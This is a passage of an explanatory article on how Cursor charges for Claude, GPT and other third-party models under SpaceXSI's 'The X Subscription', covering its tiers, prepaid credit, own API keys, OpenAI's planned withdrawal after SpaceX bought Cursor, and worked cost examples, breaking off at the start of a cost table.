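# Separate charges for Claude and OpenAI models in Cursor under The X Subscription

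## What are Cursor, SpaceXSI and The X Subscription?

Cursor is a code editor in which software developers can hand parts of their work to AI agents. The San Francisco company Anysphere makes it, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has owned Anysphere since August 2026. SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence) is SpaceX's AI unit. It makes the Grok models and was called xAI and then SpaceXAI before October 2026. On 12 October 2026, SpaceXSI began selling The X Subscription, a single plan for Grok, the assistant Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid version of the social network X. The fee covers the use of Grok models. To use another company's model in Cursor, such as Anthropic's Claude, subscribers need the $30 tier or higher and pay for that use separately.

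### What Cursor does

Cursor is a code editor, a program in which developers open, search and change the text files that make up software. Its AI assistant dates from 2023 and, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), was meant to help programmers write code and find faults in it more efficiently. At first the assistant suggested the next few lines as the developer typed. Cursor now describes the product as "AI teammates that you can give real work to".

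Such a teammate relies on an agent, a model that carries out a task in steps. A developer might ask in plain English for a page where customers can reset a password. The agent looks through the existing files, writes the code, runs it, and uses any error messages to revise it until the page works. Built In's *SpaceX Plans to Acquire AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60B* describes developers who set the higher-level direction and delegate building the system to agents. Some agents run on the developer's computer, while others, which Cursor calls Cloud Agents, run on remote machines.

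An editor of this kind relies on an AI model, which can come from another company. Cursor has its own line of models, Composer, but has also offered models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (which has since decided to leave Cursor). eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B* describes Cursor's earlier position as "the app sitting on top of other people's models".

The arrangement is useful to developers because models have different strengths and vary widely in price. A developer can give a hard design problem to an expensive model and a routine renaming job to a cheap one, or ask one company's model to check code that another company's model wrote. When a rival releases a better model, the developer can pick it from a menu and keep the same editor, settings and habits.

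### How model use gets its price

Model makers measure usage in tokens, small pieces of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. Input is everything sent to the model, including the developer's request and the files and error messages the agent sends with it. Output is everything the model writes. The API list price is the price per million tokens that makers publish for customers who use the model from their own software, through an application programming interface (API).

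In Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, the most expensive third-party model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the cheapest costs $0.10 and $0.50. Output costs five or six times as much as input for every third-party model on the list. If an agent sends 200,000 tokens of code to a model and gets 10,000 tokens back, the exchange costs $2.00 with the most expensive model ($1.60 for input and $0.40 for output) and $0.025 with the cheapest. One task can take many such exchanges, so the bill depends largely on which model is used.

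An agent tends to send the same files again at each step, and many model makers store text that the model has already processed and charge less to reuse it. For the most expensive model on Cursor's list, stored input costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. If 150,000 of the 200,000 input tokens in the example were stored, the exchange would cost about 83 cents.

Few people want to track their spending while they work, so a subscription comes with included usage, which is the amount of model use the fee covers before any further charge. The developer pays Cursor, which sends each request to the model maker or a partner that hosts the model, and pays for the tokens. If included usage covers third-party models, part of the fee goes to another company every time a subscriber uses one, and a heavy user costs far more to serve than a light one. Since the acquisition, money spent on Grok models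 has stayed within SpaceX, although SpaceX still has to pay for the computers and electricity.

A developer can also buy model access directly from a model maker such as Anthropic instead of through Cursor. The developer opens an account with the maker, receives an API key (a personal access code) and enters it in Cursor. The editor and its agents work as before, but the maker bills the developer. On individual plans, these requests use up neither the included usage nor any credit the developer has bought in advance, according to Cursor's *Usage and limits*.

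### How SpaceX came to own Cursor

SpaceX acquired the products in The X Subscription by two routes. It gained Grok and X together when it bought Musk's AI company xAI, which had already merged with X, formerly Twitter, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) is dated 31 January 2026, and SpaceX announced the deal on 2 February. People familiar with the matter valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In early May, Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and that its products would carry the name SpaceXAI, as Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026) reported.

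The Cursor deal followed in stages, starting on 19 April 2026, when Anysphere granted SpaceX a call option, a right but not an obligation to buy. SpaceX announced it two days later. Reuters reported that SpaceX could either acquire Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for a partnership. Fortune (2026) instead described a $10 billion collaboration on AI for coding and office work, with a right to buy attached. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion in November 2025, less than half the option price, though Fortune also mentioned reported talks about new funding at a $50 billion valuation.

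SpaceX exercised the option, and the two companies signed a merger agreement on 16 June. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that a listed American company must file about a major event, says that Anysphere's shareholders would be paid entirely in SpaceX shares. The agreement valued Cursor at $60.0 billion, and the number of shares would depend on SpaceX's average closing price over the seven trading days before completion. The agreement also kept Anysphere as a wholly owned subsidiary, which is why it remains the maker of Cursor.

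The acquisition took effect on 14 August 2026, according to a regulatory filing cited by Advisor Perspectives and Verdict (2026). Cursor confirmed the completion in a statement. Press accounts agree that SpaceX wanted to catch up in coding tools with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models Cursor was selling at the time.

On 4 October, a user on X asked Musk about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change." Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked the decision to President Donald Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Musk gave no timetable, but the announcement of The X Subscription, dated 12 October, uses the name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC.

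### The X Subscription and its five tiers

That announcement, SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), presents the plan as one subscription for products the company used to sell separately. Grok provides chat, voice, and image and video generation. Grok Bot provides agents for general work, and Cursor provides coding agents. On X, paying subscribers get a checkmark, tools for people who publish there, and fewer ads, or none in the main timeline on higher tiers.

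There are five tiers for individuals. The prices below exclude tax.

| Tier | Price per month | Price per year | Included usage | What the tier offers or adds in Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | – | Limited | A small allowance for chat and agents |
| Plus | $8 | $80 | Base amount | Grok and Composer models at fixed settings |
| Premium | $30 | $300 | 4 times Plus | Cloud Agents, automated code review, a choice of model settings, third-party models at extra charge |
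| Super | $100 | $1,000 | 15 times Plus | Priority access to models at busy times |
| Ultra | $200 | $2,000 | 50 times Plus | Earliest access to new products and models |

Usage rises faster than price across the tiers. For each dollar of the monthly fee, Premium gives about 7 percent more usage than Plus, Super gives 20 percent more, and Ultra gives twice as much. Moving from Super to Ultra doubles the price but more than triples the allowance, so people who run agents for most of the day get the most usage for their money. It is harder to tell how much work the allowance covers, because SpaceXSI's announcement describes the Plus amount only as "Base", without a figure in tokens or dollars. Buyers can therefore use the multiples to compare the tiers with one another, but not with a competitor's plan.

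The included usage is a Grok usage pool shared across the Grok apps, the Grok tab on X and Cursor, so generating video in Grok leaves less for coding in Cursor. The pool covers Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 as well as Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, and some models use it up faster than others. It refills every week, and unused usage does not carry over. A subscriber who runs out early can wait for the next refill, move to a higher tier or buy a top-up, which is prepaid credit. Subscribers also pay for third-party models with top-ups.

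Plus, the cheapest paid tier, offers much less than Premium. On Plus, Cursor fixes the model's effort at medium, turns off the faster mode and limits Grok 4.7's context window to 256,000 tokens. Subscribers get no Cloud Agents and cannot use their own API keys. They can choose among the three Grok models and Composer 2.5, but a developer who wants another company's model, or control over speed and effort, needs Premium at $30.

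SpaceXSI supports the $30 price by noting that Premium combines the benefits of three older subscriptions, SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+, which cost $90 a month together. This saves money for someone who would have bought all three, but a developer who wants only a code editor has to compare Premium with the old price of Cursor alone.

New customers could buy the plan from 12 October, and SpaceXSI said it would reach all countries over the following days. Companies can buy Premium, Super and Ultra seats at the same prices as individuals and can mix the tiers within a team, but they cannot buy Plus seats. Large organisations negotiate a price and share one pool of usage among all their employees.

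People who already paid for SuperGrok, Cursor or X Premium can keep their current plan with its price and features, or switch once the option appears in their billing settings and get a refund for the unused part of the old plan. Cursor customers who don't switch stay on standalone plans such as Pro, Pro+, Ultra and Teams, which Cursor now calls "legacy" plans, while the company sells the editor to new customers as part of The X Subscription. Some plan names overlap. "Ultra" can mean the old Cursor plan or the new $200 tier, and "Premium" can mean the new $30 tier, an old type of Cursor seat for teams or the paid version of X.

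## Which models cost extra in Cursor, and what did earlier plans include?

Claude, Gemini and all other third-party models cost extra under The X Subscription, whereas the standalone Cursor plans put part of the monthly fee towards them. SpaceXSI says in its announcement that third-party models "are still available in Cursor on Premium and above" and that it charges for them "separately at API list prices, through top-ups".

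Cursor's *Pricing* confirms that Premium, Super and Ultra include no allowance for third-party models. According to Cursor's documentation, subscribers pay for these models from the first request, using prepaid credit. Individual plans charge the list price, plus 10 percent on eligible models if customers want their data kept in a particular region. Cursor gives Claude, GPT and Gemini as examples of models that cost extra, although OpenAI proposed in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) to cut off its models in Cursor on 12 November.

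### A Grok request and a Claude request

Suppose a Premium subscriber asks an agent to fix a login page. In one exchange, the agent sends the model 200,000 tokens of code and gets 10,000 tokens back.

The subscriber needs no credit to use Grok 4.7 unless the weekly Grok usage pool is empty. Cursor sends the request, counts the tokens and deducts an amount from the pool, and the editor's settings show how much is left. At Cursor's price of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, the exchange is worth 46 cents. If the pool is already empty, the subscriber pays that sum from prepaid credit.

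To use Claude Opus 5.5, the subscriber must first buy credit on Grok's billing page. Cursor passes the request on, counts the tokens and deducts the price from that credit. Its price for a million tokens with Opus 5.5 is $4 for input and $20 for output, so the exchange costs $1.00, even if the subscriber has used none of that week's pool. The first exchange of a task can cost more because text that the model stores for reuse costs $5 per million tokens instead of $4. Storing all 200,000 tokens would raise the price to $1.20, and later steps could then reuse them at $0.20 per million.

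Settings also affect Grok's price. Grok 4.7 costs twice the standard price in fast mode or for a request with more than 256,000 input tokens, and three times the standard price when both apply. These prices apply to use beyond the pool, but they also roughly indicate how quickly the pool empties. In the forum thread *First-party models 'Percentage Pricing'*, Cursor explained that on the standalone plans, Grok 4.5 in fast mode used up the allowance faster per token than the cheaper Composer 2.5.

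### Composer, automatic selection and Tab

SpaceXAI's announcement and Cursor's price page mention only Grok models, but Composer 2.5 also draws from the pool. Once the pool is empty, Composer costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, much less than Grok 4.7. Cursor groups both as "Cursor models" and says it trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI.

Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model, has three modes: Cost, Balance and Intelligence. Individual subscribers get only Cost mode, and only on Premium and higher plans. Cursor counts a request in Cost mode as a request to one of its own models, "whatever model serves it", so the subscriber pays nothing extra even if a third-party model handles the request.

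On 24 August, Cursor began charging for every Auto mode at the list price of the model it picked, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation. Under the current documentation, that method now applies only to Balance and Intelligence, which are for teams and large organisations.

A developer who picks Grok can still be charged for Claude, because an agent sometimes hands part of a task to a subagent, a second agent that may run on a different model. Cursor warns that a subagent can use a third-party model while the menu still shows Auto, Grok or Composer, and that Cursor charges list price for those requests. It does not explain what the subagent does if the subscriber has no credit.

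Tab, the feature that suggests code as the developer types, is unlimited on the standalone Pro plan and doesn't count towards the allowance, as Cursor confirmed in the forum thread *Pro subscribers should retain basic features (Tab) + clearer usage metrics*. Cursor's pricing and usage pages for The X Subscription give no rule for Tab, so it is unclear whether it draws from the weekly pool.

### How prepaid credit works

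Subscribers can buy credit manually or switch on Auto Top-up, which charges their saved payment method whenever the balance falls below a threshold they choose. Auto Top-up is off by default, according to Cursor's *Usage-based charges*. Subscribers can also cap their additional usage for the month, and Cursor pauses that usage at the cap even if they have credit left.

Credit currently expires 365 days after purchase. Cursor's *Plans and billing*, a page about Grok Bot, rules out refunds for spent credit and otherwise refers subscribers to SpaceXSI's refund rules. It is unclear from Cursor's own pages whether customers can get a refund for unspent credit.

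When the balance reaches zero, requests to third-party models stop because they cannot draw on the pool. The subscriber can keep using Grok or Composer until the pool is empty. Cursor promises never to lower the quality or speed of requests when someone reaches a limit, but does not say whether an agent halfway through a task with Claude can finish.

Cursor acknowledges that usage can also briefly exceed the monthly cap before the system reacts. On standalone plans, it credits the excess if the customer doesn't raise the limit in the same billing period, but it makes no such promise for The X Subscription.

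Most of this system comes from Grok. In June 2026, xAI began replacing the separate daily limits on Grok's chat, image and other products with one shared weekly allowance. xAI's *FAQ*, last updated in July, describes extra credits that cost at least $5, expire after a year and can renew automatically. xAI also told customers that an action cost more when paid for with credits than within the allowance. The X Subscription applies this system to Cursor, but Claude has no weekly allowance, so subscribers pay full price for every Claude request.

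On Cursor's standalone plans, by contrast, customers who use up their monthly allowance can continue with "on-demand" usage, also at API prices, and pay for it afterwards. Individuals have to switch this on, while for teams it is on unless an administrator turns it off. The X Subscription makes a surprise bill less likely, since individuals who leave Auto Top-up off cannot spend more than the credit they have already bought.

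### Teams and Enterprise

The same basic rule applies to Teams and Enterprise plans, but most requests to third-party models carry a Cursor Token Rate of $0.25 per million tokens on top of the list price. Cursor applies the rate to input, output and stored text, so the $1.00 exchange with Opus 5.5 would cost a team about $1.05. The rate also applies when a company uses its own API key.

Grok, Composer and all requests in Cost mode are exempt. So are third-party models whose price for stored text is below $0.10 per million tokens at every price level. Claude Haiku 5.5 qualifies, with prices of $0.01 and $0.05. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is not exempt because its price is exactly $0.10.

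A team shares one pool of prepaid credit, and only administrators can add to it. Teams also have Balance and Intelligence modes, which individuals don't. These modes can send a request to either kind of model, and the team pays from its credit when the request goes to a third-party model. Cursor's published rule for third-party models is the same for Enterprise customers, who pay list price plus the token rate.

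### From counted requests to separate pools

Cursor's Pro plan originally included 500 requests a month. A short question counted the same as a long job, although requests to some models counted for more. On the few request-based plans that still exist, a request to the version of Claude 4 Sonnet that reasons before answering counts as two.

In mid-June 2025, Cursor replaced Pro's request count with $20 of usage at API prices. AiNews reported that this covered about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and that one team had used up a $7,000 annual subscription in a day. Developers complained more about the lack of clear notice than about the prices, and Cursor offered refunds for unexpected charges between 16 June and 4 July. After the change, how long an allowance lasted depended largely on the model, but subscribers could still spend it on Claude.

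By the summer of 2026, Cursor had split included usage on most plans into two pools, one for Auto and Composer and one for models charged at API prices. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, after SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor but before it owned the company. Cursor put Grok in the pool with Auto and Composer and renamed that pool "First-party models", according to an answer in the forum thread *Clarification needed*. Enterprise customers kept a single pool for all models. Tech Dev Notes recorded new names for the pools on 22 July, "Cursor Models" and "Other Models".

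The split let Cursor raise one allowance without raising the other. That summer it doubled included usage for Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5, with no end date. The increase did not cover Claude, GPT or Gemini, according to an answer in *Now Available 2x Included Usage*. Cursor also halved the price of Grok 4.5 for a couple of weeks. A subscriber who moved from Claude to Grok therefore got more usage for the same fee months before The X Subscription existed.

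On the newer Teams plan, Grok and Composer drew on the third-party pool once their own was empty, according to *Teams' first-party model pool*. Heavy use of Grok could therefore use up some of the allowance for Claude.

On 31 July, Bingojr asked in *Usage Page $$ to Token Amount?* (2026) why Cursor's usage page had switched from dollars to tokens. Kevin Neilson replied for Cursor that the change was deliberate. He wrote that the dollar amounts had confused individual subscribers because they were often higher than the price of the plan. The change also affected smaller teams that buy online, including one with $30,000 of usage in that billing period. Neilson told these teams that administrators could still get cost data through an API, but that individuals no longer had a dollar breakdown by model.

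The second change came on 24 August, ten days after SpaceX completed the acquisition. Tech Dev Notes recorded that Cursor had deleted the promise of "at least $20" of third-party usage from its documentation. Pro, Pro+ and Ultra still included the Other Models pool, but without a published minimum. This doesn't prove that Cursor made the pool smaller. The revised documentation also listed Start, a plan sold in India that includes only Cursor's own models.

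Some subscribers found the remaining allowances small. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), published five days before The X Subscription went on sale, quotes a $200 Ultra subscriber who had used about 21 percent of a monthly quota on "exactly one small task" with Opus 5.5. A subscriber on the $20 plan warned that a month's allowance would last half a day. These are individual complaints, and the first is hard to reconcile with earlier figures. If Ultra still included $400 of usage, 21 percent would be $84, enough for more than four million tokens of output. Either the allowance had shrunk or the agent had done far more work than the subscriber realised.

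### What the standalone plans included

The clearest figures for third-party usage date from before the deletion. Amplifying, a site that compares coding tools, took the individual allowances below from Cursor's documentation in mid-2026. When it checked prices in September, it listed Teams at $40 per user.

| Standalone plan | Monthly price | Included usage at API prices | Usage per dollar of the fee |
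|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | $20 | $1.00 |
| Pro+ | $60 | $70 | $1.17 |
| Ultra | $200 | $400 | $2.00 |
| Teams, older version | $40 per user | $20, shared by all models | $0.50 |

On the newer version of Teams, Cursor replaced the $20 with two separate pools. Customers who stay on one of these plans keep that plan's third-party allowance.

Amplifying also reports that, across a set of 358 coding tasks, the average cost per task at API prices was $1.47 with Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor and 7 cents with Composer 2.5. At the Opus average, the Pro allowance would have covered 13 tasks a month and the Ultra allowance about 270.

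Cursor describes Grok and Composer usage on these plans only as "generous" and gives no comparable figure. In *Question about First-party models pool limits*, it declined to give a multiple between plans for that pool, though it did describe Ultra as roughly 20 times Pro in total volume. In the thread about Tab, a Pro subscriber had used $19.33 at listed prices and only 9 percent of the quota. If the percentage rose in proportion to spending, the full quota was worth about $215. That is one account with its own mix of models, but it fits Neilson's remark that included usage was often worth more than the fee.

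### Does Premium replace $90 of subscriptions?

SpaceXSI claims that Premium combines the benefits of three older subscriptions worth $90 a month, and their prices do add up to $90. Amplifying's *grok build* lists SuperGrok at $30 and X Premium+ at $40 in July 2026, and Cursor Pro cost $20.

The claim about benefits is more accurate for Grok than for Claude. Premium includes Grok and Composer in Cursor, and SpaceXSI promises more coding usage with them than Pro gave. Premium doesn't include the third-party usage that came with Pro. A subscriber who wants $20 of Claude a month, as on Pro, has to buy it as credit, which brings the total to $50. That is still well below $90 for someone who would have paid for all three subscriptions.

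Few people may have needed all three. shareallai's *AI Subscription Comparisons* reports that by 7 April 2026 X was selling Premium+ with SuperGrok included. The site is a weak source because it resells accounts, but if it is right, the $90 includes Grok twice and the old price was $60. Premium with $20 of credit would then save $10 a month.

Cursor's own rules show a smaller overlap of the same kind. Cursor Pro, SuperGrok and X Premium+ each gave the same level of access to Grok Bot, and anyone who paid for all three got only one allowance.

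### Does each new tier give more usage per dollar?

SpaceXSI also claims that "each comparable new tier" gives more usage per dollar than the plan it replaces. It supports this with a narrower promise of at least twice as much coding usage "with our models" as on the comparable Cursor plan.

If the promise of twice the usage is true, subscribers get more Grok and Composer usage per dollar than before. Premium costs 50 percent more than Pro, so it would provide at least a third more usage per dollar. Ultra costs $200 under both systems, so it would provide at least double. If Super at $100 is the successor to Pro+ at $60, the gain would be at least 20 percent. For teams, SpaceXSI claims "3x more" coding usage, and the cheapest seat has fallen from $40 to $30. If "3x more" means three times the old amount, that seat would provide four times as much usage per dollar.

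Neither company publishes the size of the old pool or the new one, so outsiders cannot check the promise. Standalone plans had a monthly allowance, which someone who does most of their coding in one week of the month could spend entirely in that week. The new allowance is weekly, so that person now has only a week's share before paying for extra usage. The new pool also covers Grok's other products, so using them can leave less for coding, whereas individual standalone plans gave Grok Bot its own weekly allowance.

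The claim is false for third-party models. None of the new tiers includes any usage of these models, so the included usage per dollar of the subscription fee falls to zero, from $1.00 on Pro, $1.17 on Pro+ and $2.00 on Ultra. The drop is largest for Ultra subscribers. Going by the mid-2026 figures, an Ultra subscriber who switched to the new $200 tier would have to buy $400 of credit a month to get the same amount of Claude usage.

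## Are OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still available in Cursor?

Cursor still sells access to Anthropic's Claude, but it is unclear whether it still sells access to OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI proposed to cut them off on 12 November 2026. Cursor's price list still included them on 23 November, but the list may have been out of date. Developers can also use GPT in Cursor with their own API key or through an OpenAI extension, neither of which depends on OpenAI's contract with Cursor.

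### OpenAI's notice of 28 August

Two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to wind down its contract to supply models to the editor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Until then, Cursor could keep offering the OpenAI models it already had but would get no new ones, starting with Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, citing two earlier disputes. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company. In 2026, Musk admitted under oath that xAI, as SpaceXSI was then called, had violated OpenAI's terms.

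The second dispute concerned distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. MindStudio, a software company, thinks distillation was the main fear behind OpenAI's decision, because a competitor can use it to build a nearly equal model cheaply. A code editor can easily collect such output, since developers' requests and the models' answers pass through it. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of doing this.

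The timing also reflects the contract, which gave OpenAI only a limited period to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI has not said how long that period was. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it could have lost the right to cancel. It gave 76 days' notice, which it described as the maximum under the contract.

OpenAI is an interested party because it competes with SpaceXSI in models and with Cursor in coding tools, and it now recommends its own coding agent, Codex, to the affected developers. Its notice praised Cursor's team, with whom it had worked for nearly four years.

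Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and chief executive, reminded users that Cursor had been "one of the very first users of OpenAI", according to Pipeline Mag's *OpenAI Cutting Off Cursor Shows Who Really Owns Your Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated article. The article describes an editor's model menu as a supply contract between two companies, with no part for developers.

European law gives those developers little help. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

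### How much did Cursor depend on OpenAI?

Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's model traffic at about 5 percent, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. The other 95 percent includes Claude, Cursor's own Composer, Grok, Google's Gemini, and models from Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but Tom's Guide doesn't give a breakdown.

The most important figure is the share of traffic that Cursor's own models handled. If Grok and Composer had handled 75 percent, for example, third-party models would have handled 25 percent. OpenAI's 5 percent would be a fifth of that third-party traffic, and Claude could have served at most 20 percent of the total. Cursor had good reason to expect heavy use of its own models, since it had doubled their included usage that summer.

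It is also unclear what Truell counted as traffic. A share of requests can differ widely from a share of tokens, and both can differ from a share of spending. In Cursor, GPT-5.6 Sol costs $20 per million output tokens and Composer 2.5 costs $2.50, so the same amount of output costs eight times as much with Sol.

The figure also doesn't measure how many developers would miss GPT. Someone who writes most of their code with Composer and uses GPT to check the difficult parts adds little to OpenAI's share, but would still notice the loss.

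### Did the shutoff happen?

SpaceXSI began selling The X Subscription, which charges separately for OpenAI's models, on 12 October, one month before the proposed shutoff of those models in Cursor. If the shutoff went ahead, subscribers who had bought a top-up for GPT could still spend the credit on other models.

In early September, the two companies had not yet agreed on a final date for ending access. On its help page for Cursor users, OpenAI described 12 November as a proposal and warned that Cursor might end access sooner. OpenAI promised to publish the official date once both companies had confirmed it.

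On 12 November, Cursor's *Available models* still listed OpenAI's models for Premium and higher tiers. It recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, alongside Claude Opus, for complex tasks with several steps.

Eleven days later, Cursor's price list had 17 entries for OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, all payable with prepaid credit. Cursor hid 14 of them by default. The other three were versions of GPT-5.6:

| Model | Position in the GPT-5.6 range | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
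|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Smallest | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Middle | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Top | $4 | $20 |

This is the last documented status, but it does not prove that OpenAI was still answering requests from Cursor. On 23 November, Cursor's list still described Sol's price as a promotion running through 21 November, so at least one entry was out of date. Cursor could also have left models on the list after losing access to them.

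OpenAI appears to have carried out its decision to withhold new models from Cursor, whose list stops at GPT-5.6. GitHub (2026) made OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, available in its competing coding assistant, Copilot, on 4 September, one week after the notice. GitHub bills Astra at the provider's list price.

A full shutoff would also affect companies that let Cursor choose the model. For Auto's Balance and Intelligence modes, Cursor requires Grok 4.6 and recommends GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. If an administrator blocks one of the recommended models, the quality of the selection falls, and blocking both turns the feature off. A company that does not allow Claude Opus 5 could therefore lose both modes if GPT-5.5 is no longer available, unless Cursor changes the rule.

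### What does an own API key restore?

A developer with an OpenAI API key can keep using GPT for chat and for agents that run on the developer's own computer. OpenAI recommends this itself. The key does not restore GPT in the rest of Cursor:

| Part of Cursor | Does an own OpenAI key work? |
|---|---|
| Chat | Yes |
| Agents on the developer's computer | Yes |
| Tab | No |
| Auto | No |
| Cloud Agents and Automations | No |
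| Cursor's command-line program | No |
| Cursor's API and software development kit | No |

The developer has to pick the model from the menu. A ChatGPT subscription does not cover OpenAI's charges for these requests, so the developer needs an API account with its own billing.

Under The X Subscription, developers can use their own API keys on Premium, Super and Ultra but not on Plus, according to Cursor's *Bring your own API key*. A developer who wants to pay OpenAI or Anthropic directly therefore still has to pay SpaceXSI at least $30 a month to use their models in Cursor's own chat and agents.

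A user's own API key still works after Cursor's included usage runs out, but only for models from the company that issued the key. In the forum thread *The use of OWN API KEY*, a user who asked about a Gemini key was told that Gemini would keep working, with Google billing the user, but Composer would be unavailable until the included usage reset or the user paid Cursor.

#### Why Cloud Agents do not accept a key

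The editor sends the key to Cursor with every request. Cursor assembles the final prompt and passes it to the model maker, but does not store the key on its servers. This works while the editor is open on the developer's computer.

Developers can't use their own keys with Cloud Agents, which can keep calling a model for hours after the developer disconnects. Because no editor would be present to supply the key, Cursor would have to store a copy. A reply in the forum thread *Why is BYOK not available on cloud agents* ("BYOK" stands for "bring your own key") said that Cursor deliberately avoids storing keys. The same restriction applies to Automations and the command-line program. Cloud runs also use rented computing time, which Cursor charges for in any case.

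Developers can overlook the difference in billing between local and cloud agents. In *Cursor not respecting BYOK in Cloud Agents*, a user who had entered an Anthropic key expected Anthropic to bill all Claude use. Anthropic billed the local agents, but Cursor charged for the cloud agents as on-demand usage. Under The X Subscription, prepaid credit would cover Claude use in cloud agents instead.

#### Which models a key covers

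Developers with an Anthropic key can use every Claude model that Anthropic sells through its API. Cursor says OpenAI keys cover "standard, non-reasoning chat models". Read literally, this would exclude all three versions of GPT-5.6, which Cursor describes as reasoning models in its price list.

The restriction may be out of date. In *Cannot use openai models*, a user running a mid-August version of Cursor got an "Invalid API key" error when trying GPT-5.6 Luna with a new OpenAI key. A whitelist in the user's OpenAI account caused the error, and removing it solved the problem. This is only one case, and it involved the smallest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI says the available models depend on the customer's API account, and MindStudio expects future OpenAI models to work in Cursor this way too, but neither confirms that GPT-6 Astra does.

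Cursor's Zero Data Retention policy, which limits what model makers may keep, does not apply to requests made with a user's own API key. The model maker's privacy policy applies instead. Cursor advises teams that rely on Zero Data Retention to use its built-in models.

Requests made with a developer's own key still pass through servers that SpaceX owns. OpenAI recommends this method anyway, so its decision to stop supplying Cursor evidently does not extend to every use of GPT in the editor. Developers who bring their own keys are OpenAI's direct customers and accept its terms themselves.

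#### Codex and other routes

OpenAI also offers Codex as an extension for Cursor. It opens in its own panel, works with either an eligible ChatGPT subscription or an API key, and does not need Cursor's model menu. Because Codex has its own agent, it leaves Cursor's chat, agents and Tab unchanged. The developer in effect uses Cursor as a text editor and OpenAI for the AI work. Tom's Guide suggested this could be the better long-term choice for people who want OpenAI's latest models.

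Companies that already buy AI models through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure can connect that account to Cursor. Gateways such as OpenRouter, which give access to several companies' models through one account, may also work. These connections have the same limits as using one's own key, and some model settings may not carry over. OpenAI warned that Cursor could change any of these features.

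### Claude since the acquisition

Anthropic has continued to supply Cursor with new models since SpaceX bought Cursor. Cursor's list of 23 November shows four Claude models by default: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic published the system card for Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, in September 2026, a month after SpaceX completed the purchase. By then OpenAI had decided to withhold Astra.

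To prevent harmful use, Anthropic stores what developers send to Fable 5.1 and what the model returns. It does not train on this data. Enterprise customers, and teams and individuals who have switched on Cursor's Privacy Mode, must approve the storage before using the model. If a request triggers a security safeguard, Claude Opus answers it instead.

Anthropic has withdrawn access from competitors before. In June 2025, it cut back direct access to Claude for Windsurf, another AI code editor, while OpenAI was reportedly preparing to buy the company. MindStudio mentions this restriction but wrongly links it to a purchase by Google. It also lists past restrictions on Claude for OpenAI and for xAI, now SpaceXSI.

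Pipeline Mag counts OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor as the second time in fifteen months that a coding tool has lost a family of models because of its buyer. In both cases the supplier objected to the buyer, not to the editor. Anthropic, the supplier in the earlier case, withdrew its models from Windsurf before any sale to OpenAI had gone through, whereas OpenAI waited until SpaceX owned Cursor.

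A direct competitor of Anthropic now owns Cursor, so Anthropic could have left the editor by the same reasoning it applied to Windsurf. It is unclear whether Anthropic's contract has a change-of-control clause like OpenAI's. Tom's Guide described OpenAI as the first major provider to change its relationship with Cursor after the acquisition, and asked whether others would follow.

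## How much does a developer who uses Claude in Cursor pay?

A developer on Premium pays $30 a month plus the list price of every token that Claude reads or writes. For 20 substantial agent tasks a month, the total is about $65 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $93 with Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. On Cursor's old Pro plan, which existing customers can keep, the same work would cost about $35 with Opus or $63 with Fable. A $20 Claude subscription would probably cover the Opus work, but the developer would have to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of Cursor's.

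### What does one agent task cost?

The cost of a task depends on three quantities: fresh input, which the model reads for the first time, cached input, which it has already processed and stored, and output. Each has its own price per million tokens:

task cost = (fresh input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

A task might use 200,000 tokens of fresh input, 1.8 million of cached input and 30,000 of output. An agent would reach roughly these input totals in 20 steps if each step added 10,000 tokens of files and error messages and the model reread everything that came before. With Opus 5.5, the fresh input costs $0.80 (0.2 million tokens at $4 per million), the cached input $0.36 (1.8 million at $0.20) and the output $0.60 (0.03 million at $20).

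The table applies Anthropic's own list prices to three of its models.

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | One task | 20 tasks |
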